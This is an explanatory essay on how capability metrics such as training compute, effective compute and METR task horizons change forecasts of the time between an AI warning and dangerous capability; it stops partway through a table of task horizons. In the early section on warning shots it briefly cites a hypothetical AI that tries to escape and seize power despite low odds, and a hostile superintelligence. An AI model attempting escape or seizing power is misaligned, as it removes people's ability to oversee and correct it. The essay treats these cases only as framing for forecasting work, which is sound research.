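# How the choice of capability metric shapes estimates of the time left before dangerous AI

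## Where does a capability metric enter an estimate of lead time?

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), lead time is the calendar time between a warning about AI and the arrival of the danger. The term is also used for natural hazards, where a tornado warning may come only minutes ahead, a hurricane warning anything from hours to weeks, and a drought warning sometimes months. The length of the lead time matters because laws, treaties and safety research are slow, and a response that takes five years is of little use if the danger is two years away.

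There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare warnings with, so forecasters have to calculate lead time from estimates of how capable AI systems were when the warning came, how capable they would have to be to cause the catastrophe, and how fast they are improving. Each of these estimates requires a capability metric, which is a rule that gives each AI system a number for its capability. Researchers use several metrics, and the same observations can yield a lead time of two years or twenty, depending on the metric and the units in which a forecaster extrapolates it.

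Some definitions of "warning" are stricter than others. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses "warning shot" only for an event that changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the people who matter, including governments and AI researchers. Its leading example is an AI that tries to escape and seize power although it knows that it has a 1% chance of success, gets part of the way, and fails. The post puts the probability of something like this at about 5%. A looser definition is more convenient for measuring lead time. It counts any event or test result that gives evidence of a danger before any system can cause it, so lead time starts at the warning whether or not anyone heeds it.

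Lead time ends at the danger threshold, the level of ability at which an AI system could cause a catastrophe that people could not stop. AI can reach this threshold well before the catastrophe itself. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, also on LessWrong, distinguishes the "point of no return" from extinction and notes that people might pass it without noticing and go on living happily for a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control presents a framework for tracking warning shots and telling policymakers about them before the point of no return.

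*Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster mild enough to serve as a warning would almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI than the one to fear, since humanity would already have lost to a hostile superintelligence. The page is pessimistic about how people would respond to such a warning. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better defences. But if the page is right that the warning would come from a much weaker AI, the time left after it depends on the size of the gap in ability between the two systems.

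Five metrics will come up repeatedly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data since a reference year. A task horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of task horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many tests (benchmarks) into a single number. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, scores a model on head-to-head comparisons, and the gap between two models' ratings implies the chance that one beats the other.

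### Distance divided by speed

The basic estimate is the one a traveller would make:

lead time = (danger threshold − level at the warning) ÷ speed

The level at the warning is the score of the best frontier model at that date, where a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence. Speed is the average number of units the frontier gains per year on the way to the threshold. Davidson's takeoff model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the same division to estimate the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. In its simplest version, the gap is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in effective compute, and crossing it at half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years.

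A capability metric enters the estimate when somebody sets the danger threshold. "Able to cause a catastrophe that people could not stop" contains no number, so the forecaster has to choose one, such as a quantity of FLOP, a task horizon in hours or a score on an index. The choice of metric affects which systems count as dangerous. A threshold in training compute misses a model that reaches the same ability with less computation and better algorithms, while a threshold in effective compute is meant to include it. It is also hard to convert a threshold from one metric to another afterwards. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public records on 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR task horizon. The sample is one researcher's selection, not a census, but seven systems provide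 little data for converting between those two metrics.

The metric also affects how the forecaster measures the distance to the danger threshold. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 4 hours, progress began at 1 hour, and the danger threshold is 64 hours. The model has then covered 3 of the 63 hours between start and threshold, or about 5% of the way. It is equally correct to count in doublings, in which case the model has covered two out of six, or a third of the way.

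The metric also enters, with its largest effect, when the forecaster chooses which curve to extrapolate. To predict future progress from past speed, the forecaster must assume that something stays constant, such as the number of points gained each year or the factor by which the score grows. In practice, the chart's axis often determines which assumption the forecaster makes. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the data assumes growth by a constant factor if the axis is logarithmic, and by a constant amount if it is linear.

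Costa similarly says that a dated forecast needs an exact definition of the target, an axis for measuring progress, and a rule for deciding when the target has been reached. He adds practical conditions. For example, if the axis is training compute, the forecaster needs systems whose compute and outcomes are both recorded, or a model of why the figures are missing.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

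The harm that the choice of units can do depends on the metric's type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes of unit preserve their meaning.

An ordinal scale shows which of two things is ahead, but not by how much. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. Because these numbers are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithms would keep every ranking and lose no information. The same is true of any other order-preserving rescaling.

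On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The only changes that preserve an interval scale have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values is not an interval scale.

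A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the two objects are at about 333 K and 303 K, so the hotter one is only about 10% hotter.

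A metric can be a ratio scale for one thing and an ordinal scale for another. Twice the FLOP is exactly twice the arithmetic, and a two-hour task takes exactly twice as long as a one-hour task, but neither is necessarily twice the capability. The step from one hour to two is also not necessarily as large an advance as the step from two to three. There is dispute over whether any of the metrics is linear in capability, but much less over whether a higher value usually means a more capable system.

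The division above gives the same lead time if the forecaster replaces every score x with ax + b, because b drops out when the starting level is subtracted from the threshold, and a cancels because it appears in both distance and speed. If the forecaster instead replaces every score with its logarithm or its square, in general nothing cancels and the lead time changes. The procedure is somewhat odd, because periods of time are on a ratio scale, as Stevens noted, so the forecaster can call one lead time double another, yet there may be good evidence only that the metric used to calculate them ranks systems in the right order.

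This problem can be serious in school testing. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, point out that economists treat exam scores as an interval scale although the scores only rank students. They imagine a test that gives one point each for reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, where each skill requires the one before. There is no reason the three points should be worth the same. In their invented class of forty children, the gap between the two groups is 0.73 standard deviations when each skill counts one point, but it could be anything from 0 to 1.20 under other scales that keep every child's rank.

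Bond and Lang then turned to real data. In one American survey, the reading gap between black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade on the published scale. Across their analysis, they found order-preserving rescalings that showed no growth in the gap over these years and others that doubled it. The growth of a gap over a few school years is a speed, which is one of the two quantities in the lead-time formula.

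Something similar happens with AI tests. Costa took six models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and fitted a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a given difference on MMLU went with an equal difference on MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages, 1.98 in logarithms of the scores, and 0.98 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). Six models can't establish much about how the two tests relate, and the tests differ in content as well as difficulty. But changing the scale moved the slope from about 1 to about 2 without changing how the models ranked on either test.

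Researchers can still do arithmetic on ordinal scales. Stevens conceded that psychologists did it constantly, often with fruitful results, but he asked for caution about the conclusions. More constructively, Bond and Lang suggest tying scores to an outcome people care about, such as later earnings, and using that outcome to determine how far apart the scores are. For AI, the outcome of interest would be danger, which is harder to observe than earnings.

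### What a rescaling cannot change

Rescaling a capability metric without changing the order of its values cannot change when models reached past thresholds. For example, the day a model first completed four-hour tasks is also the day it first scored two doublings above one hour. Rescaling also does not change how models rank or whether a given threshold is still ahead.

Replotting a finished forecast on a different scale does not change its date. If a curve crosses 64 hours in June 2030, switching to a logarithmic axis changes the curve's shape, but it still crosses 64 hours in June 2030. The date changes only if the forecaster discards that curve and fits a new straight line to the same data on the new axis. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, so the two forecasts are similar over the past data, especially if there are few points, and then diverge.

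Two forecasters can accept the same measurements and the same danger threshold and still estimate lead times that are decades apart. Suppose a model's task horizon grew from 1 hour to 4 hours over the past year, the warning comes today, and the danger threshold is 64 hours. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

One forecaster expects the horizon to keep doubling twice a year, as it did during the year when it rose from 1 hour to 4. Going from 4 hours to 64 takes four more doublings, so the threshold is 2 years away. The other expects the horizon to keep gaining hours at the same rate. It gained 3 hours in the year and has 60 to go, so the threshold is 20 years away. If progress were instead steady in the square root of the horizon, which also preserves every ranking, the threshold would be 6 years away.

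| Scale on which progress is steady | A year ago | Now | Danger threshold | Lead time | Horizon one year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 4 | 64 | 20 years | 7 hours |
| Square root of hours | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 years | 9 hours |
| Doublings above 1 hour | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 years | 16 hours |

The estimate can also be shorter than 2 years. If a model fails at a constant rate as it works through a long task, that rate is inversely proportional to its horizon, so it fell by three quarters during the year. If it keeps falling by the same absolute amount per year, it will reach the level that corresponds to 64 hours in a little under four months, and zero about a week later. The two measurements don't rule this out. Few people would defend a line that ends in a model that never fails, but rejecting it requires a view about how AI progress works, and the other three lines also rest on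 such a view.

The choice of curve also determines how much an error in the threshold changes the lead time. Suppose the forecaster put danger at 64 hours and the right figure was 128. Correcting the error adds six months to the lead time on the doubling curve and more than 21 years on the hours curve. A forecaster who expects the same number of hours to be added each year therefore needs a more precise threshold than one who expects doublings, for whom an error by a factor of two changes the lead time by only one doubling time.

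The division requires a metric to rise steadily over time and to keep doing so. It does not strictly require the metric to be linear in capability, so it is only partly a serious objection that nobody has shown one to be. A long record that is straight on one scale and bent on the others is evidence for extrapolating on the straight one. Two measurements provide no such evidence, because a straight line passes through two points on any scale. A third would help a good deal, because the horizon a year from now should be near 7, 9 or 16 hours depending on the scale, as the last column of the table shows. But waiting for it uses up lead time. If the doubling curve is right, half of the two years will have gone by the time the forecaster can tell, and even a record that has been straight for years can bend before it reaches the threshold.

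### Why the assumption stays out of sight

Forecasters normally report a date and a range around it. The range comes from the scatter of the data around the fitted line, and sometimes also from uncertainty about the threshold. It is calculated for one capability scale and seldom accounts for the possibility that the scale is wrong.

In the toy example, suppose the 4-hour measurement is rough and the true horizon today could be anywhere from 3 to 5 hours. The forecaster who expects doublings then reports a lead time of 1.6 to 2.8 years, while the one who expects a steady gain in hours reports about 15 to 31 years. Both ranges account for the measurement error, yet they are about 12 years apart. Averaging the central estimates gives 11 years, which neither forecaster believes and which would be a poor basis for planning whichever of them is right.

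Costa describes a mistake in published forecasting, where people leave choices about the measuring instrument unstated and then read a narrow confidence band as if it covered them. The instrument can change even when the name of the metric stays the same. When METR revised its task suite from version 1.0 to 1.1, seven systems had measurements on both. Costa estimated that one doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with so few systems the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.02 to 1.39). Taken at face value, this estimate turns a doubling time of six months on the old suite into five months on the new one, with no change in the models. Error bars from a line fitted only to the old figures would not have accounted for this kind of revision.

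The omission has an innocent explanation. Statistical software can compute an interval for a slope once somebody has chosen the axes, but it has no comparable routine for choosing them. For that, the forecaster has to weigh arguments about what drives progress and assign a personal probability to each curve. These probabilities look less rigorous than a fitted interval, and forecasters tend to replace them with a phrase such as "if the trend continues". In the toy example, that phrase applies equally to the forecast of 2 years and the forecast of 20.

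## What do training compute and effective compute measure, and what do they miss?

For a language model, there is a standard shortcut for counting training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

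If the developer keeps the model's size secret, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the chips' top speed, the length of the training run, and the share of top speed achieved in practice. The usual figures for GPT-3 are 10,000 chips, 125 trillion operations per second each, and just under 15 days, which comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. The chips ran at about a fifth of that speed, which brings the estimate back to 3 × 10^23. For most models, outsiders have to guess this share, and a guess of two fifths for GPT-3 would have doubled the estimate.

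Forecasters and lawmakers like training compute partly because it can be estimated in advance. Developers have to book their chips ahead of time, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, but they can't test a model until it exists. Training compute is also hard to game, since training a model on the test questions raises its score but not its FLOP. And estimates of training compute go back well over a decade, while most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within a few years.

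Training compute has grown quickly and fairly steadily over that record. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier Epoch figure of 4.1 a year for a broader set of notable models. Training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months at the higher rate and 20 months at the lower.

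Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, frontier training compute rises from the European threshold to the American one in under a year and a half. These thresholds trigger duties such as safety reporting and are not meant to mark the point at which models become dangerous. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can change the threshold in response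 to better algorithms or hardware.

### Where training compute fails as a distance

Suppose a forecaster puts the danger threshold at 10^28 FLOP of training compute, and the best model today used 10^26. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the lead time is just under three years. This estimate is right only if a FLOP keeps producing the same amount of ability, an assumption that held up poorly in 2025.

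OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes widespread disappointment with it. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better, yet Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute. A forecaster who measured OpenAI's progress over those six months in FLOP would have found a negative rate, from which no lead time could be calculated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar comparison between GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier. GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Training compute usually grows fivefold in a year, so by this metric GPT-5 was a year behind a model that it equalled.

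This is partly because developers now improve models a great deal after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains came from later training alone, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. California's definition counts the FLOP used in reinforcement learning, but developers publish little about this training, so outside estimates mostly cover pretraining.

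Developers can also improve a model's abilities after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Ho and Berg (2025), of Epoch AI, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens when its extended thinking is switched on, and it scores higher on many tests. Its training compute is the same in both cases. If a warning were based on the model without extended thinking and a danger threshold on the model with it, the distance between them in training FLOP would be zero.

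Developers can game the count through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can stay below a threshold that an equally capable model would otherwise exceed.

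Public data on compute are also incomplete. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini family when Ho and Berg wrote, and there seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. This seriously limits the metric's use in estimating when a danger will arrive, since frontier models will presumably be the first to pose it. Developers still know their own figures, so the metric remains usable in a law that requires them to report.

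### Effective compute

The obvious repair is effective compute, which adjusts FLOP for quality much as economists adjust prices for inflation. As a formula:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better recipe (algorithms and data together) reduces the training compute needed for the same result. Suppose reaching a certain score takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the 2023 recipe and 10^24 FLOP with the 2024 recipe. The gain is 3, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the 2024 recipe has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 in 2023 FLOP. For a developer, according to the blog post *Compute Multipliers*, a discovery that raises efficiency by 20% is like getting 20% more chips.

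If training compute grows 5 times a year and training recipes become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15 times a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) expresses effective compute as a starting level multiplied by the product of annual growth factors raised to the power of the number of years. It splits the growth of raw compute into higher spending and cheaper hardware, which is useful if one expects budgets to stop growing before chips stop improving.

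Measured by effective compute, GPT-5 does not have to count as a step backwards, because better training methods may have more than offset its lower training compute. But calculating effective compute requires measuring the gain from those methods, which is much harder than measuring FLOP.

### How researchers estimate the gain

The cleanest method is to train models of several sizes with both the old recipe and the new one, then plot each model's loss against its compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers pick a loss that both recipes reach and compare the FLOP each needed. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f, such that the new recipe with C/f(C) FLOP does as well as the old recipe with C. If f(C) is constant, the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic chart and one number describes the whole improvement.

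Such experiments are expensive, so outside researchers run them with tiny models. To study frontier models, they have to work backwards from the benchmark scores of models that companies have released.

Ho and Berg did this for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Using compute estimates and scores for OpenAI's GPT models, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts score from pretraining compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The estimate was about 9 times what GPT-4o had used. Across this test and two sets of competition mathematics problems, early reasoning models performed about as well as ordinary models with roughly 10 times the compute, although Ho and Berg think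 the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

The figure of 10 has large error bars (1 to 100 for the Claude models), and it combines gains from extra training with gains from longer thinking at run time. In the Claude models, each contributed about half, so part of this "training compute" is really compute used at run time. The figure also depends on the test, so giving a model a single effective compute number requires deciding which tests count. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts, and one of the tests with little sign of improvement involves guessing where a photograph was taken. The gain from o1 was therefore around 10 on science questions and would be close to 1 on the photograph test.

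Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid relying on any one test by using a capability score inferred from 38 benchmarks together. They assume that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the increase in capability from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. An improvement of Δb in the recipe is then worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the reasoning that models within a generation share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

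The result depends heavily on k, which determines how much AI progress is credited to compute. Its value is estimated from twelve models by one company, four from each of three Llama generations. With the k of Llama 2, the estimated gain from better recipes is 4 times a year, and with that of Llama 3.1 it is 20 times. Taking the generations together, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no progress in recipes.

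### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was 3 times a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models, so it is best read as history. The statistical model also assumed that all developers have equally good training recipes at any given date. Ho has since called this assumption clearly false and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

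*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other end of the range. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates strict limits on AI development. The analyst, Scher, studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score levels on a benchmark index, he found the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median estimate across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the levels was about 60-fold.

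Unlike the other estimates, Scher's measures what he calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has achieved it. Followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The leader has no better model to learn from, so distillation can make catch-up very fast without advancing the frontier. Estimating the time left before the first dangerous system requires the frontier rate, so using Scher's figure of 60 would be a mistake.

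It is also unclear whether 60 is right even for catch-up. In the comments on the full version of Scher's post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the results varied wildly between score levels. One level showed a fall of 2 times a year and another nearly 30,000. He first blamed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that explanation but kept his general objection. He added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes recent progress look faster than it is.

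Scher and Shah disagreed less than it first appeared. After taking the earlier literature into account, Scher expected an overall rate of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. He predicted that the compute needed to match one strong DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much lower figure by experiment. They took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Measured jointly, the two raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. One reason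 Patel and Han give for this figure being below 3 is that some improvements help only in models much larger than theirs.

Most of the gain came from data, which supports Millidge's earlier argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). This also makes the measured gain depend more on the choice of test. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a well-known text collection, did worse than models trained on an older and much smaller one, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The models trained on the Pile might well have done better on a coding test.

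| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training included | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (around an overall guess of 20×) |
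| Patel and Han | Small experiments, pretraining only | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

Ho contributed to the estimates in the first three rows, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent teams would be. Headline numbers can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published estimates of 3 to 4 times a year describe quite different things, with two measuring the efficiency of training and the third measuring the efficiency of running a finished model.

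Davidson's takeoff model has a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, crossing that gap takes 3.4 years with a threefold annual efficiency gain and 2.7 years with a sixfold gain. The extremes of Ho and colleagues' range, 1 and 50, give 5.7 and 1.7 years. The fiftyfold disagreement about efficiency therefore changes the lead time by a little over a factor of three, partly because raw compute keeps growing even if efficiency doesn't improve.

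The estimate of efficiency gains matters even less if the forecaster defines the danger threshold by comparison with past progress. Suppose the remaining distance to danger equals the progress of the last three years. A higher estimate then increases both that distance and the speed of progress in the same proportion, so if the trend holds, the lead time is three years whatever the estimate. The estimate matters most when the threshold is a fixed quantity of effective compute derived from an independent argument.

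### Gains that depend on scale

All of these annual rates treat the gain as a single number, the same for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. They trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

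loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as loss falls, from 7.9 times at one level of loss in the experiments to 29 times at a lower one.

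By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that many smaller improvements since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size they tested. When they extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, all the improvements they considered gave a combined gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of this gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20 times.

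The exact total deserves little confidence because it is extrapolated from experiments that stop several orders of magnitude short of 2023 compute budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to nearly 36,000, even if the curve has to pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. There is better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows within the tested range, and the paper cites similar findings for speech models.

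Scale dependence is a problem for effective compute as a metric because the rate of progress depends on which old recipe is chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but it is a constant factor of 2, and so has a growth rate of zero, when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The constant 2 is in doubt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts rises with compute and reaches a factor of 7 or even 20. The growth rate compared with ordinary transformers would then be above zero, but the measured rate of progress would still depend on the recipe chosen for comparison.

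Some of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency came from running known algorithms at larger scale. A forecast in which compute growth slows, because of regulation or a power shortage, for example, can therefore overstate progress if it keeps efficiency improving at its historical rate. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, estimated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute rising as it actually did, and would double about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. With no growth in training compute, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute would take nearly 8 years at the faster rate and more than 14 at the slower.

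Future progress may not follow the slower rate. Forethought points out that larger budgets may make new algorithms worth discovering, so past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to what researchers would find at a much larger fixed budget. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement more to better data than to scale.

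### When no amount of compute would be enough

The most damaging objection to effective compute is that it may be undefined. It compares a new training recipe with the compute that the old one would have needed to match it, and there may be no such amount. For example, more compute would never have enabled a text-only model to interpret photographs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that if an algorithm's performance levels off, the gain can be undefined above that level, or informally "infinite". Ho and Berg add that a large gain can imply a pretraining run that would need more text than exists.

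This objection matters for estimates of lead time. Suppose the danger threshold is an ability that no 2024 training recipe could reach at any scale. The threshold is then infinitely far away in 2024 FLOP. An extrapolation in that unit would imply that models will never reach it, which would be dangerously reassuring if a new recipe were going to get them there next year.

The best reply is to compare each training recipe with the one just before it, which avoids having to estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match GPT-5. Statisticians estimate inflation since 1980 in a similar way, although no sum of money would have bought a smartphone then. They compare each year's prices with the previous year's, using goods sold in both, and multiply the annual changes together. GPT-4o could already answer a fair share of the questions that o1 answered better, so it makes sense to ask how much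 more compute would have closed that gap, and 9 times is a usable answer.

This seems right for a short step, but errors accumulate over a long chain of comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 times produced a gain of only 7.9 times when combined. If the gains depend on scale, the product also depends on the size of model used for each comparison. A comparison between neighbouring recipes also uses only tasks that models from both can do, so it leaves out whatever the newer recipe made possible for the first time, which could easily include a dangerous ability.

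If training compute grows fivefold a year and training efficiency sixfold, slightly more than half of a four-order-of-magnitude gap in effective compute (on a log scale), a factor of over 100, has to come from training methods that nobody has invented yet. A forecaster can assume that these methods will arrive at the past rate, but nobody can measure their gains until models have been trained with them.

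## What does a task horizon measure?

A task horizon comes from testing finished models, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to guess how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. METR introduced the metric in 2025 and expresses it in hours of human working time. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The hours therefore measure how difficult a task is and don't show how long an AI can work alone.

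### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) bases the first version of the metric on 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and mostly involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that count as eight hours each. A program scores every answer. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and calls the new version Time Horizon 1.1.

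METR timed the longer tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and paying them bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

METR then gives each model the same tasks, with tools for running code, and now makes six attempts at each. It fits a curve to the results:

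P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and α determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and α = 0.87, with α defined for natural logarithms. Its chance of completing a four-hour task is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 0.8, and σ(x) = 0.8 when x = log 4, or about 1.39. The task therefore has to be shorter than h by a factor of e^(1.39/0.87), or about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

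Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are typically 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap is much larger for some models. On version 1.0 of the suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was a record, while the second was about the same as for older models. A forecaster who followed the 80% horizon would have seen almost no progress in a model that looked like a large step forward at 50%.

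The choice of success rate hardly changes the estimated speed of progress over the whole period since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%. The choice does change the estimated time left before a model reaches a danger threshold. If danger requires 80% success on tasks of a given length instead of 50%, and the model's 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the model needs 2.3 more doublings than it would under the 50% standard, which adds about 16 months at that pace.

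### The series and its doubling times

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. The table shows METR's estimates for later models. The last column draws partly on rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Blank cells mark estimates missing here, and the release date shown for Claude Mythos Preview is the month of its evaluation.

| Model | Date | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1, January 2026 | Version 1.1 after correction in March 2026 |
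|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | | 3.5 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | | | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 hours |
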